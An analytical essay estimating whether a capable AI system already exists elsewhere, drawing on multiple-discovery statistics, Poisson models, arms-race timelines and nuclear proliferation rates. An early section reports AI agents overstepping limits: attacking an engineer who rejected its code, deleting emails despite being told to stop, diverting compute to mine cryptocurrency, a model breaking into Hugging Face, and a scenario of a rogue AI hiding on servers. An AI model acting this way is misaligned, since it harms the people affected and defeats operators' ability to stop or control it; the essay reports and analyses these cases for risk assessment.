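# Does a capable AI system already exist elsewhere? Base rates and the argument from diffusion

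## What the claim says and what it takes to test it

According to the argument from diffusion, once one group can build a technology, somebody else already has it or soon will, because technologies spread. People who apply this argument to artificial intelligence usually either think that a system comparable to the best publicly known one already exists in another laboratory or country, or suspect that a dangerous system is already running somewhere outside its makers' control. Both conclusions rest on the true premise that AI methods spread quickly, but they need more steps than their supporters usually spell out.

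Oliver Sourbut, a computer scientist, sets out the premises in *Is the cat out of the bag?*, an essay adapted from his April 2025 memo. He argues that not long after someone can make powerful AI, practically anyone might be able to. By powerful AI he means systems that can act on their own, develop new technology and in principle maintain or upgrade themselves. He reasons that computing power gets exponentially cheaper, that AI techniques tend to be simple once somebody has found them, and that much of the know-how is already out. Nobody has a complete design, but the range of plausible designs has narrowed, and competent engineers far from the leading companies can see roughly what it includes. Sourbut has never worked on advancing frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time), but says he had a good sense of a plausible research path by 2021. Followers can save further time by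 stealing a trained model, by distillation (training their own model on the outputs of a stronger one), by reading papers and by hiring people away. He adds that none of this is inevitable, since a tightly guarded project would slow some of it and a few buyers hoarding the chips might too.

These claims concern what is feasible and for whom. A system is feasible when at least one group could build it with existing knowledge, money and computing power, whether or not anyone has. Sourbut also expects a short lag between the first system of a given capability and the first comparable one from another group. Neither point shows that a second system exists today. If the first appeared last month and the lag is a year, every premise in the essay can be true while only one system exists.

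### Existing, dangerous, loose

*Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) starts from incidents instead. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, lists three from the weeks before his article came out in March. An AI agent, a system that takes actions on a computer by itself, published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code. Another bulk-deleted the emails of Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, while she told it to stop. A Chinese agent diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Krueger calls three cases in three weeks a pattern and writes that rogue AI is no longer hypothetical.

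"Rogue" here means disobedient. Yue ended her episode with what Krueger describes as the digital equivalent of pulling the plug, and the mining agent used the system on which it was already running. Nothing in his account indicates that any of the three systems was beyond its operator's ability to shut down. Below, "loose" describes that separate condition, in which a system runs where nobody responsible for it can shut it down.

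Krueger draws much the same line in a later post, *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*. He thinks it is basically guaranteed, if nothing changes, that someone's individual copy of a superintelligent system will go rogue. He says this already happens with today's agents, which are not yet capable enough to stop people from unplugging them. The post also illustrates the worse condition with a scenario exercise in Washington, in which the players responded to a rogue AI by shutting it down internationally, going as far as unplugging the servers. Locking things down properly took them a few months, and by then a very capable system was hiding on a few computers. The exercise shows what a loose system would be, but it isn't evidence of how often one would occur.

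The looser usage is still common. *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* (Nathan Gardels, 2026) bases the claim in its title on an OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In *…but have the weights left the server?*, Krueger asked a narrower and better question about the same incident, which was whether the model had copied its weights, the trained numbers that make it up, to an outside machine. He thought this was not all that likely, but wanted OpenAI to demonstrate that it had not happened.

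There are three claims: that a comparable system exists elsewhere, that it is dangerous, and that it is loose. They need not all be true together. The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) warns about a company that trains an AI as good as the best humans at every cognitive task and keeps it hidden. Such a system would probably be dangerous, yet its owner could switch it off. A weak program mining cryptocurrency on a forgotten server would be loose and hardly dangerous. If the leading system is dangerous, a comparable one generally is too, and may be in less careful hands, but showing that it is loose takes separate evidence.

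### How likely is it that at least one other group has it?

The usual way to estimate the probability that a capable AI system already exists elsewhere is to start with a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. The estimate depends heavily on which cases are chosen as comparable, known as the reference class. A rival's frontier model could count as a scientific discovery, an expensive state programme like the atomic bomb, or one more software product, and each class has its own history of how fast others followed. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that no standard interpretation of probability escapes this difficulty, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) defends statistical tools for making many predictions at once, but concedes that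 they cannot solve the problem for an individual case. Whether a second system exists is an individual case, so these tools don't remove the difficulty here.

Suppose, though, that someone has settled on a probability for each group. Let N groups be able to build the system, and let each have a chance p of having done so by now, independently of the others. One group has failed to build it with probability 1 − p, all N have failed with probability (1 − p)^N, and so the chance that at least one has it is

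1 − (1 − p)^N.

If ten groups each have an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) applies the same formula to a related problem, in which several well-meaning people could each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous finding. Each judges independently and sometimes wrongly. In one example, each person has about a 16% chance of going wrong, so with four people the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

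The result is very sensitive to N. With three able groups instead of ten, the 65% falls to 27%. With ten thousand groups, even a one-in-a-thousand chance each makes it practically certain that at least one has succeeded. AI Impacts' *AGI in a vulnerable world* (2020) describes the conditions under which N would be that large: AI progress is limited by software ideas rather than computing power, individuals can afford more and more computing, and organisations are bad at keeping software secret. If progress is instead limited by the need for a very large number of scarce chips, N is a handful.

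The 65% figure is also sensitive to the assumption that the groups succeed or fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) works through a related problem, the chance that several safeguards all fail. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together. If the ten groups always succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds drops from 65% to 10%.

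Real AI developers lie somewhere between. They buy similar chips, read the same papers and try related methods, so they tend to run into the same obstacles. A simple model shows the effect. Suppose success depends on a shared condition, such as a known training method continuing to work at a scale people can now afford. The condition holds with probability q. If it fails, nobody succeeds; if it holds, each of the ten groups succeeds independently with probability r. In every row below, q times r is 10%, so each group's own chance of success is the same as before.

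| Chance the common condition holds (q) | Each group's chance if it does (r) | At least one of ten has succeeded | At least one of the other nine has, once a particular group is known to have succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 65% | 61% |
| 50% | 20% | 45% | 87% |
| 20% | 50% | 20% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 100% |

The last two columns move in opposite directions as the groups become more dependent. Dependence makes it less likely that any group has succeeded, but it makes one known success much stronger evidence of others, because that success means the shared condition holds. People who argue from diffusion tend to claim both that so many groups are trying that one must have a capable system, and that if one group has it, others must too. The first claim is strongest when the groups are independent, and the second when they are dependent.

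Which column applies depends on the claim. If the claim is about a system comparable to one that a known developer has already shown, the last column applies, and shared methods support the inference that another group has one too. That inference has to allow for the lag, because r is each group's chance of having succeeded by now. If the claim is about a hidden system well beyond anything on public record, there is no known success to reason from, and shared methods are evidence against the claim.

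Bostrom and colleagues also retell a relevant historical case. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that uranium fission released more neutrons than it took to start it, so a chain reaction and an enormous explosion were possible. They report that he assumed other scientists were doing similar experiments, and that he was right. Once war broke out, the likelihood that Germany was working on a bomb persuaded him to confide in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, having decided that he had overestimated the German threat. He was right about what other scientists knew but wrong about what they would build with that knowledge. The argument from diffusion also has to infer what others have built from what they know.

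### What a group can infer from its own success

A group that has just succeeded in private faces a slightly different question, which is whether another group succeeded first. Suppose that n equally placed groups will all eventually succeed, and that one of them learns only that it has just done so. Every finishing order is equally likely, so the probability that this group came first is 1/n. The probability that another group already has the system is therefore 1 − 1/n, which is 50% with two groups and 90% with ten. The argument is appealing because it doesn't require an estimate of p.

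The economics paper *Potential Competition in Preemption Games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2010) models this situation with two rivals who each get an idea at a random moment and keep it secret. Neither can tell whether the other has the idea until the other makes a move, such as filing a patent. The paper gives the example of an academic who has a promising idea and finds nothing published on it, though someone else may already be working on it. As time passes, it becomes more likely that the rival has had the idea. In *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011), both rivals keep improving their inventions in secret. Each knows only that the other has not yet ended the race, so each has to judge the risk of being beaten from how much time has passed. In this model, rivals also hold results back longer, on average, than they would if they could see each other's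 progress, so a finished invention can exist unannounced for longer.

The ordering argument also depends on the date. Let F be the chance that a given rival would have succeeded by the day the group succeeds. The at-least-one formula, with n − 1 in place of N and F in place of p, then gives the chance that someone is ahead. With ten groups, that chance is 9% if F is 1% and 61% if F is 10%. Averaging over all the dates on which the group might have finished gives exactly 90%. So 90% is right for a group with no idea whether it is early or late, but far too high for one that finished years before anyone expected.

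Three other things break the argument. First, groups are rarely equal. A leader that would win four races out of five has only a 20% chance of being beaten, however many rivals it has. Second, both insiders and outsiders know something about who leads, because people test and compare the models that companies release. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, describes a comparison in which the UK AI Security Institute found that openly downloadable models were catching up with the best proprietary ones in cyber capabilities. Third, some groups never succeed. If each of the other n − 1 groups has only a probability s of ever succeeding, a successful group's chance of having come first rises from 1/n to (1 − (1 − s)^n)/(ns). For ten groups and s at 10%, the chance that another group was earlier drops from 90% to 35%.

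The public also can't simply reuse the argument made by the group that succeeded. Outsiders learn of a system when somebody announces it, and the first group to announce one may not be the first to have built one.

### From existence to a system nobody has noticed

A good probability that a comparable system exists would still leave the more alarming claim two steps away. The system would also have to be loose, and it would have to have gone unseen. Written out, the chance of all three is

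P(exists) × P(loose, if it exists) × P(unseen, if it is loose).

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it, so unlike the formula for at least one success, this product does not assume independence. The product shrinks quickly with each factor. If all three were one half, it would be one in eight.

Each factor calls for different evidence. Evidence on whether a comparable system exists comes from how often people make the same discovery independently and how long other groups have taken to match a costly technology or a leading AI model. Evidence on whether one is loose comes from the record of AI systems acting where their developers had not allowed it. The last factor is the chance that nobody would have noticed a loose system by now, which is one minus the detection probability.

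The two worries at the start of this section depend mainly on different factors in the chain. Someone who reasons as Sourbut does and then fears a rival's creation must assume a second builder exists, so the first factor matters most. Krueger's question about Hugging Face doesn't require a second builder, because OpenAI's model certainly existed. The first factor is therefore one, and the only doubt is whether a copy got out and whether anyone would have seen it.

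## How often discoveries are made twice

The oldest evidence on whether a second builder exists comes from the history of science. Sociologists call a discovery a multiple when two or more people or groups make it independently, and a singleton when only one does. In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 multiples collected from histories of science. Their list includes the calculus, invented by Newton and Leibniz; the position of Neptune, calculated by Adams and Le Verrier; sunspots, found by Galileo and three other observers in 1611; and the telephone, invented by Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray in 1876.

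Ogburn thought such cases showed how far existing knowledge determines what people invent. Given boats and steam engines, somebody was very likely to build a steamboat. He conceded that one could also make a striking list of things invented only once, probably including the wheel. But he gave that list little weight, because once people know about an invention they have no reason to invent it again.

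In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton, whose work made "multiple" the usual term, argued that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that look like singletons (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, many singletons are forestalled multiples, meaning that other people were working towards the same result and stopped when they heard that someone had reached it. Merton pointed to the chemist Henry Cavendish, who left many of his discoveries unpublished. Other scientists did not know about them, so they had no reason to stop, and they made the same discoveries again.

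Merton and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiples in detail. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four, and 17 had five or more. The discoveries fell within a year of each other in 20% of cases and within two years in another 18%, but in 34% the gap was ten years or more. So even among discoveries that people made more than once, someone looking a year after the first would have found a second only about one time in five.

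Forestalling surely happens, since researchers sometimes abandon projects after reading a rival's paper. But if every singleton counts as a multiple cut short, no singleton can be evidence against the theory. To estimate a rate from the lists, Merton's successors needed a model of how discoverers are distributed over discoveries.

### The Poisson model

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded men, each reaching at random for one of a thousand apples on a tree. Some apples get one hand, some get several and some get none. If discoverers land on possible discoveries in this way, independently and with an average of m per discovery, the chance that exactly k people make a given discovery follows the Poisson distribution:

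m^k · e^(−m) / k!

*Busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011) applies the same model to theorems. Time is measured from when researchers first conceive of a conjecture. Each proof arrives at a random time after that, so m grows for as long as researchers keep working on the problem without hearing of a solution. According to the essay, this simple model assumes that researchers work in isolation, which is fair for the time before e-mail, and for East and West during the Cold War.

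The chance of a second discoverer follows in a few steps. Nobody makes the discovery with probability e^(−m), and exactly one person does with probability m·e^(−m). At least one person makes it with probability 1 − e^(−m). Dividing the chance of exactly one by the chance of at least one gives the share of singletons among discoveries that anybody made at all. Whatever remains is the chance of a second discoverer, given a first:

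1 − m·e^(−m) / (1 − e^(−m))

This comes to 42% for m = 1 and 69% for m = 2. When m is small, it is roughly m/2.

With m = 1, a thousand possible discoveries should produce 264 multiples. Merton's collection also contains 264, so Price could compare the two directly. The table also gives the prediction for m = 1.4, the value psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later fitted to the same cases.

| Number of discoverers | Merton's cases | Poisson model, m = 1 | Poisson model, m = 1.4 |
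|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unknown | 368 | 159 |
| 1 | unknown | 368 | 223 |
| 2 | 179 | 184 | 156 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 | 73 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 | 26 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 1 | 2 |

The model with m = 1 fits well up to four discoverers and poorly beyond that. Simonton also fitted the model to Ogburn and Thomas's list, where he got an m of about 1.2, and to a larger collection of his own, where he got about 0.8. With his three values, the formula gives a 35% to 54% chance that a discovery with one discoverer has at least one more.

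The 42% is the share of discoveries that are made more than once, while the 61% given earlier is the chance that a particular successful group is not the only one. The 61% was for ten independent groups with a 10% chance each, which also average one success between them. With m = 1, a thousand possible discoveries have about a thousand discoverers. Somebody makes 632 of the discoveries, and 264 of those, or 42%, are multiples. But 632 of the thousand discoverers share their discovery with someone, because each multiple has several discoverers. For someone who knows only that a system exists somewhere, the chance that more than one group has built it is 42%. For someone who picks a particular group in advance and then learns that it has succeeded, the chance that another group has too is 63%, or 61% with exactly ten groups.

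Merton and Simonton drew nearly opposite lessons from the same kind of data. Merton took multiples as a sign that discoveries are inevitable. Simonton saw chance at work, since with m near 1 more than a third of possible discoveries go unmade. In 1983 the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner objected to the plain Poisson model. They found that the historical lists fitted better if making a discovery once reduced the chance of its being made again, as would happen if others stopped trying when they heard the news. On their account the number of multiples depends a good deal on how fast news travels.

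Simonton defended his reading and later ran six simulations that added complications such as communication between researchers and differences in the chance of success. All six produced the same distribution of multiples but differed in how many possible discoveries nobody made.

Given that result, we can't use a good fit in the lower rows of the table to tell these mechanisms apart or to fill in the top two rows. The row for no discoverers corresponds to feasible systems that nobody has built, and the row for one discoverer determines how often a known system is the only one. Every percentage in this part of the argument depends on an extrapolated number of singletons, which the compilers of the lists never counted.

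### Counting the singletons too

Several researchers have since tried to count duplicates within a whole population of discoveries. Matt Clancy reviews their work in *How common is independent discovery?* and estimates that around 2–3% of scientific papers have a simultaneous duplicate.

The earliest of these figures comes from Warren Hagstrom, who surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists in 1966. Of these, 63% said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, and 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. Clancy assumes that people are on average halfway through a project and so doubles the 1.2% to about 2.5% per project. That rate is consistent with the 63% if a scientist does about forty projects, which would give a 64% chance of being beaten at least once.

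Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had better data because structural biology has unusually complete records. Researchers normally deposit a protein's three-dimensional structure in the Protein Data Bank before publishing it, and the database keeps it confidential until the paper appears. The deposit records let Hill and Stein see when two teams had finished closely related work without waiting for either to publish. Between 1999 and 2017, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Most of the teams that lost the race still published, but they received about 20% fewer citations than the teams that won.

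The other estimates are rougher. Deryc Painter and colleagues looked for technical words new to evolutionary medicine and found that 5.6% of the lasting ones first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. That is probably too high, because the papers can be by the same author. Michaël Bikard looked for "idea twins", pairs of papers that later authors habitually cite together inside the same brackets. He found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers, and journals had often printed the twins back to back. The pairs are convincing, but they make a poor base rate because his method can detect only papers with enough citations in enough readable articles. The rate is about 4% if one paper in a hundred qualifies and about 0.4% if one in ten does.

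Inventions seem to be duplicated simultaneously less often than papers. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else filed first, so the patent office had to investigate when two applicants claimed the same invention. Ina Ganguli and colleagues collected all 1,329 decisions in such disputes from 1998 to 2014, which is 0.02% of the number of successful applications (about 6.3 million). Clancy also estimates that at most 8% of patented inventions get reinvented over a later decade, judging by how often examiners reject new applications because of old patents. He puts little weight on the number because some of those applicants were copying, while other would-be inventors searched the records and gave up before applying.

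If 2.9% of discoveries have a second discoverer, the formula gives an m of about 0.06, some twenty times smaller than the values fitted to the lists. The list-makers collected famous cases, which could explain the gap. But a uniform m of 0.06 also implies that only about 2% of multiples have three or more discoverers, compared with 32% in Merton's collection.

A simple mixture can produce both numbers. Suppose 2% of the discoveries people make belong to crowded problems, with m = 2, and 98% to quiet ones, with m = 0.03. Then 2.8% of all discoveries have a second discoverer, close to Hill and Stein's figure, and 27% of the multiples have three or more discoverers, close to Merton's. Nearly half of the multiples come from the crowded problems. I chose the proportions to match both numbers. Other mixtures would also work, but only if m varies a great deal from problem to problem.

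In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) found that kind of variation on a much larger scale. They scored more than 40 million journal articles. An article scores high when later papers cite it without also citing the work it builds on, which they took as a sign that it had displaced its most-cited reference. Among papers published from 1900 to 2020, they found 12,564 with high scores and at least 100 citations, and they counted papers that had displaced the same reference as multiples of one another.

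The number of discoverers per multiple had a long tail, with very large groups far more common than a Poisson model predicts. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in Merton's cases, in 1,434 of Simonton's and in 880 from the Protein Data Bank. They conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions.

The long tail is well supported, since it appears in four collections assembled in different ways, but it doesn't show that discoveries are inevitable. A long tail means that a few problems have many solvers, which is compatible with most problems having one or none. Displacing the same paper is also a lenient test of whether two papers made the same discovery. High-scoring papers share a field with the reference they displace 62% of the time, against 1.5% by chance, but two papers in one field can displace the same predecessor while answering different questions.

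The problems that attract the most teams are mostly those that people can see will matter. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations a protein structure would earn, using only what scientists knew before starting work on it, and found that the more promising proteins drew many more teams. The most popular cluster of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster. Clancy calculates that if an idea has a 2–3% chance per year of occurring to someone else, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody else publishes it within twenty years. At 10% per year, which he offers as a plausible guess for an important idea, the chance falls to 12%.

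A more capable AI system is one of the most visible prizes in research, so the 2–3% figure for ordinary papers is surely too low a starting point for the ideas behind one. The figures from lists of famous discoveries are closer, though they have their own problems.

### From discoveries to AI systems

People who compile lists of multiple discoveries look for successes. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, admitted that historians usually know who made a discovery but not how many others worked on the same problem and failed, so nobody knows how many competent people must attack a problem before a solution becomes likely. He warned that if funders supported only one or two of them, the discovery might be far from inevitable. This gap is serious for AI because the chance that a capable system already exists elsewhere depends heavily on the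 number of able groups, which the lists omit.

The lists also leave out discoveries that their makers never revealed, which is the kind of case someone who suspects a hidden AI system is asking about.

The number of multiple discoveries also depends on what counts as the same discovery. Ogburn and Thomas credited the principle of hydrostatics to both Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived some eighteen centuries apart. They also credited the nebular hypothesis, on the origin of the solar system, to both Kant and Laplace, though they acknowledged that Laplace had worked it out in more scientific detail. Ione (1999), in *Multiple Discovery*, describes a harder case. Two people in Pennsylvania made X-ray pictures six years before Wilhelm Röntgen did and filed them away. William Crookes noticed that photographic plates fogged near his tubes, and complained to the manufacturer about defective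 goods. Whether X-rays are a multiple discovery depends on whether seeing an effect without pursuing it counts as discovering it.

Mathematics allows a stricter test, because one can check whether two people proved the same theorem. Whitty (2014), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, finds many simultaneous discoveries, including Cook's theorem, a founding result in the theory of which problems computers can solve efficiently. *Re-inventing Willis* uses an even stricter rule and counts a rediscovery only when someone reaches the same result in the same way. By that rule, the branching process, a model of how family lines grow or die out, had at least half a dozen discoverers between the 1840s and 1944. Multiple discoveries therefore occur even under a strict definition, although a paper about reinvention will naturally feature models that people reinvented.

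The same choice arises with AI. If "comparable" means a chatbot of broadly similar quality, a second one is easy to find. If it means a system that can do one particular dangerous thing equally well, the existence of a rival chatbot is only weak evidence that there is a second one. It is a mistake to use the loose meaning to establish that a second system exists and then the strict one to explain why that is alarming, because the second system may lack the dangerous ability.

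The Poisson model also assumes that researchers work in isolation. AI developers don't, and neither did many of the scientists on the lists. Li and colleagues say that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed the double helix independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, but Watson and Crick had used data from Franklin's laboratory. A duplicate discovery that grew out of shared data is weaker evidence than an independent one that the discovery was bound to happen everywhere.

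Wars offer a rough test of what happens when scientists stop sharing their work. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger studied the First World War, which cut the share of citations to work from the enemy side by 85%. Judging by the titles of their papers, scientists on the two sides worked on increasingly different topics each year until the war ended, rather than continuing to make the same discoveries in parallel.

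George Borjas and Kirk Doran describe something similar for Soviet and American mathematics during the Cold War. The statistician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer before he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Clancy cautions that the most important results may have crossed the border or been found on both sides, since opening the border had no obvious large effect on the quality of mathematics.

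For AI, this counts against confident claims about an isolated project. The longer the project has been cut off, the less outsiders can infer about it from what everyone else has found.

Timing weakens the inference further, because a discovery that will eventually be made twice may not have been made twice yet. Simonton's highest value, m = 1.4, gives a 54% chance that a second discoverer ever appears. Combined with Merton's gaps, it gives about an 11% chance that the second has appeared within a year of the first, and about 20% within two years. Merton's cases date from 1600 to 1950, when news and equipment moved slowly, so the gaps in AI are probably shorter.

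Once an AI system is public, however, rates of independent discovery understate the chance that a comparable one exists elsewhere. Scholars of multiples exclude anyone who learned of the first discovery before making the second, but a rival that catches up by copying still has a comparable system. The rates apply most directly to a system that nobody has announced.

The largest difference between scientific papers and frontier models is cost. One team can often write a paper in a year or two with equipment it already has, and a second team can do the same without anybody's permission. Engineers do sometimes duplicate expensive machines. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle independently invented the jet engine in the 1930s ((Roughly) Daily, 2025). But inventing the engine was a separate achievement from producing it in quantity, and building a frontier model is more like producing the engine,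 since it takes scarce chips and a great deal of money as well as the idea.

Merton's view of genius suggests another way for the inference to fail. He thought that if a great scientist's discoveries had stayed unknown, others would eventually have made them, but that it would have taken a considerable number of lesser scientists, each finding a part. If a leading AI developer resembles Merton's genius, other groups may together have found every technique its system uses, without any one group having combined them.

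## How long costly technologies took to spread

Anyone with the right training can have an idea, but building an expensive machine also takes money, scarce materials and an organisation that lasts for years. The arms and space races of the twentieth century are therefore better evidence about such machines than lists of discoveries are. The rivals mostly agreed on what to build and differed in how soon they could build it.

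In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI systems far more capable than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists when countries first had each of six technologies that both the United States and the Soviet Union treated as strategically important. He also estimates how many months the leader was ahead of its nearest follower.

| Technology | Leader | Nearest follower | Gap in months | Third country |
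|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 | Britain, 1952 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 | Britain, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 | China, 2003 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 | Britain, 1968 |
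| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 | Britain, 1979 |

The median gap between the first and second country to have one of these technologies is 20 months. The second country had it within a year in three of the six cases, and within three years in four of them. That is faster than Merton's multiples, only 20% of which had a second discoverer within a year, as one would expect of two rich governments watching each other closely.

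Bostrom concluded that the leader in a strategically important technology typically has a head start of between a few months and a few years. He wanted to know whether that would let one AI project leave all the others behind. If an AI system went from human level to far beyond it within days or weeks, a project with a lead of a few months would finish before the next one began. If the transition took decades, several projects would be going through it at the same time. For transitions of intermediate length, he thought either outcome was possible, and gave an example in which the first project has a six-month lead. Its system takes nine months to reach the point where it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to become vastly superhuman. The leader then finishes while its rival's system is still three months from doing most of the work of improving itself.

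During the gap between the first system and the second, anyone who suspects that a second already exists is wrong. Only the United States had an atomic bomb for 49 months after July 1945, although the whole world knew after Hiroshima that one could be built and the Soviet government was trying as hard as it could to build one.

The gaps in Bostrom's list are probably shorter than those for expensive technologies in general, because he chose cases that both superpowers cared about and in which both succeeded. The United States landed people on the Moon in 1969, and no other country has done so. Including crewed Moon landings would add a gap of more than half a century.

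The gap before the third country is also much longer than the gap before the second. Only the fusion bomb reached a third country within five years. Two countries put people into orbit or to the edge of space within a month of each other, and the next one followed 42 years later. Some of the later dates also overstate what the followers had developed themselves. Britain's long-range missiles in 1968, for example, were Polaris missiles bought from the United States. So the table supports expecting a determined rival to catch up, but gives much less support to expecting many others to do so.

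As with multiple discoveries, the length of a gap depends on what counts as the same thing. The 36-month gap in the fusion row runs from the American test of a two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1952 to the Soviet test of a comparable bomb in November 1955. The row's 1953 date refers to a device that Soviet physicists exploded that August, which drew only part of its energy from fusion. Counting that device as comparable would shorten the gap to nine months.

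Bostrom also gives an example of a technology that was first developed in secret. Academics published two of the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, in 1976 and 1978. Cryptographers working for the British government had found both by the early 1970s, and Britain confirmed this only in 1997. An outsider who suspected that the ideas already existed elsewhere would have been right. But the British work took a handful of mathematicians and almost no equipment, so it was more like writing a scientific paper than building a bomb. Bostrom thought large software projects might be a better analogy for AI than bombs or rockets, but found it hard to give clear time gaps between competing projects, because companies release software in instalments and competing products rarely do exactly the same things.

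### Who could have built the bomb, and who did

The atomic bomb is the best-documented case of an expensive and dangerous technology that many countries could have copied. Eight countries have announced a nuclear test, and two others built nuclear weapons without announcing a test.

| Country | First test | Help from outside |
|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | Britain and Canada took part in the project |
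| Soviet Union | August 1949 | Spies supplied the American design |
| Britain | October 1952 | Its scientists had worked on the American project |
| France | February 1960 | Some of its scientists had worked on the wartime project in Canada |
| China | October 1964 | Soviet advisers and equipment until 1960 |
| Israel | None announced; probably armed by about 1967 | France supplied a reactor |
| India | May 1974 | Canada supplied the reactor that made the plutonium |
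| South Africa | None announced; first device about 1979 | Largely its own enrichment process |
| Pakistan | May 1998 | Centrifuge designs that an engineer took from the Netherlands |
| North Korea | October 2006 | The Soviet Union trained scientists and supplied a research reactor |

Almost every country in the table had help, so these are cases of diffusion in the literal sense and provide little evidence about independent invention. The help came from few sources, so an outsider who knew which governments and laboratories were sharing could have guessed fairly well which country would be next.

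Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device was close to a copy of it. Soviet designers also had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, which they tested in 1951. Judging by that date, the stolen design saved them around two years. The copy still took four years, mainly because the Soviet Union had to find uranium and build reactors and chemical plants to produce the plutonium.

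Getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium is the hardest part of building a nuclear weapon. Political scientists say a country has nuclear latency if it has the technical capacity to make a bomb, whether or not it has made one. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, measured latency by listing every plant that could enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. They found 241 such plants, which 31 countries had worked on between 1939 and 2012. Ten of those countries went on to build nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann (2024) gave an updated figure of 33 capable countries in a December talk, *Influence Without Arms*. *Atomic Ambiguity*, a paper on how latency affects cooperation between states, puts the number of armed countries at thirteen, probably because it includes Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, where Soviet warheads remained after 1991.

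Earlier researchers had counted many more capable countries, from 34 to about 69, because they looked at ingredients such as engineers, steel and research reactors. One widely used index gave its highest score in 2001 to Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela, none of which could make the material for a bomb. Fuhrmann and Tkach found that of the 69 countries that had operated a research reactor, only 31 had an enrichment or reprocessing plant, and 10 had nuclear weapons. The other 38 had never pursued either process. Counting every company with some chips and some machine-learning engineers would likewise overstate the number of capable AI developers.

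Even 31 is a generous count, because it includes countries such as Yugoslavia, whose laboratory-scale plants could make only small amounts of plutonium.

### A rate of building

Converting these counts to a yearly rate makes them easier to compare with the probabilities used for AI. The rate is per capable state-year, meaning one year in which one country could make bomb material but had no bomb.

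Fuhrmann and Tkach report that the number of countries with working plants changed little after the early 1970s, and that it was 22 in 1987. Suppose it averaged 20 from 1972 to 2012, and that about eight of those already had weapons. That leaves 12 countries for 41 years, or 492 state-years. Between 1945 and 1971 the number of capable but unarmed countries rose from almost nothing, and if it averaged five, that adds another 135. The total is about 627 state-years, during which ten countries armed:

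10 / 627 ≈ 1.6% per capable state-year.

If the total is off by a third in either direction, the rate is between 1.2% and 2.4% a year. At 1.6%, a country that can make a bomb has about a 15% chance of making one within ten years, and a 50% chance within about 43 years.

People who infer that a technology has been built because it is feasible must be assuming a far higher rate. If a capable country took five years on average to build a bomb, the rate would be 20% a year, more than twelve times the historical rate. At that rate, all but a few of the 31 capable countries would have nuclear weapons by now.

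The average hides a sharp fall in the rate over time. Six of the ten countries armed before 1972, during roughly 135 state-years, a rate of 4.4% per state-year. The other four armed during the later 492 state-years, a rate of 0.8%. The earlier rate is based on a small and uncertain number of state-years, and it is high partly because the first countries built their plants to make bombs, whereas later ones often wanted fuel for power stations. Still, only a very large error would make the two rates equal.

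Even at the lower rate, some country is quite likely to acquire nuclear weapons within ten years. With 12 countries at 0.8% a year each, the at-least-one formula gives a 62% chance that one or more will, although the chance for any particular country is under 8%. Someone who predicts a new nuclear power in a given decade will therefore probably be right, but will usually be wrong if they also name the country.

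### Why most capable countries stopped

In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, Singh and Way (2004) compared countries that explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000 with countries that did none of these. They found that a country's level of economic development mattered, but so did its security and trade. Countries facing serious external threats were more likely to seek the bomb, while those that had a great-power ally to protect them or traded heavily with the rest of the world were less likely to. Capacity is therefore one predictor among several, and the others relate to whether a country wants a bomb.

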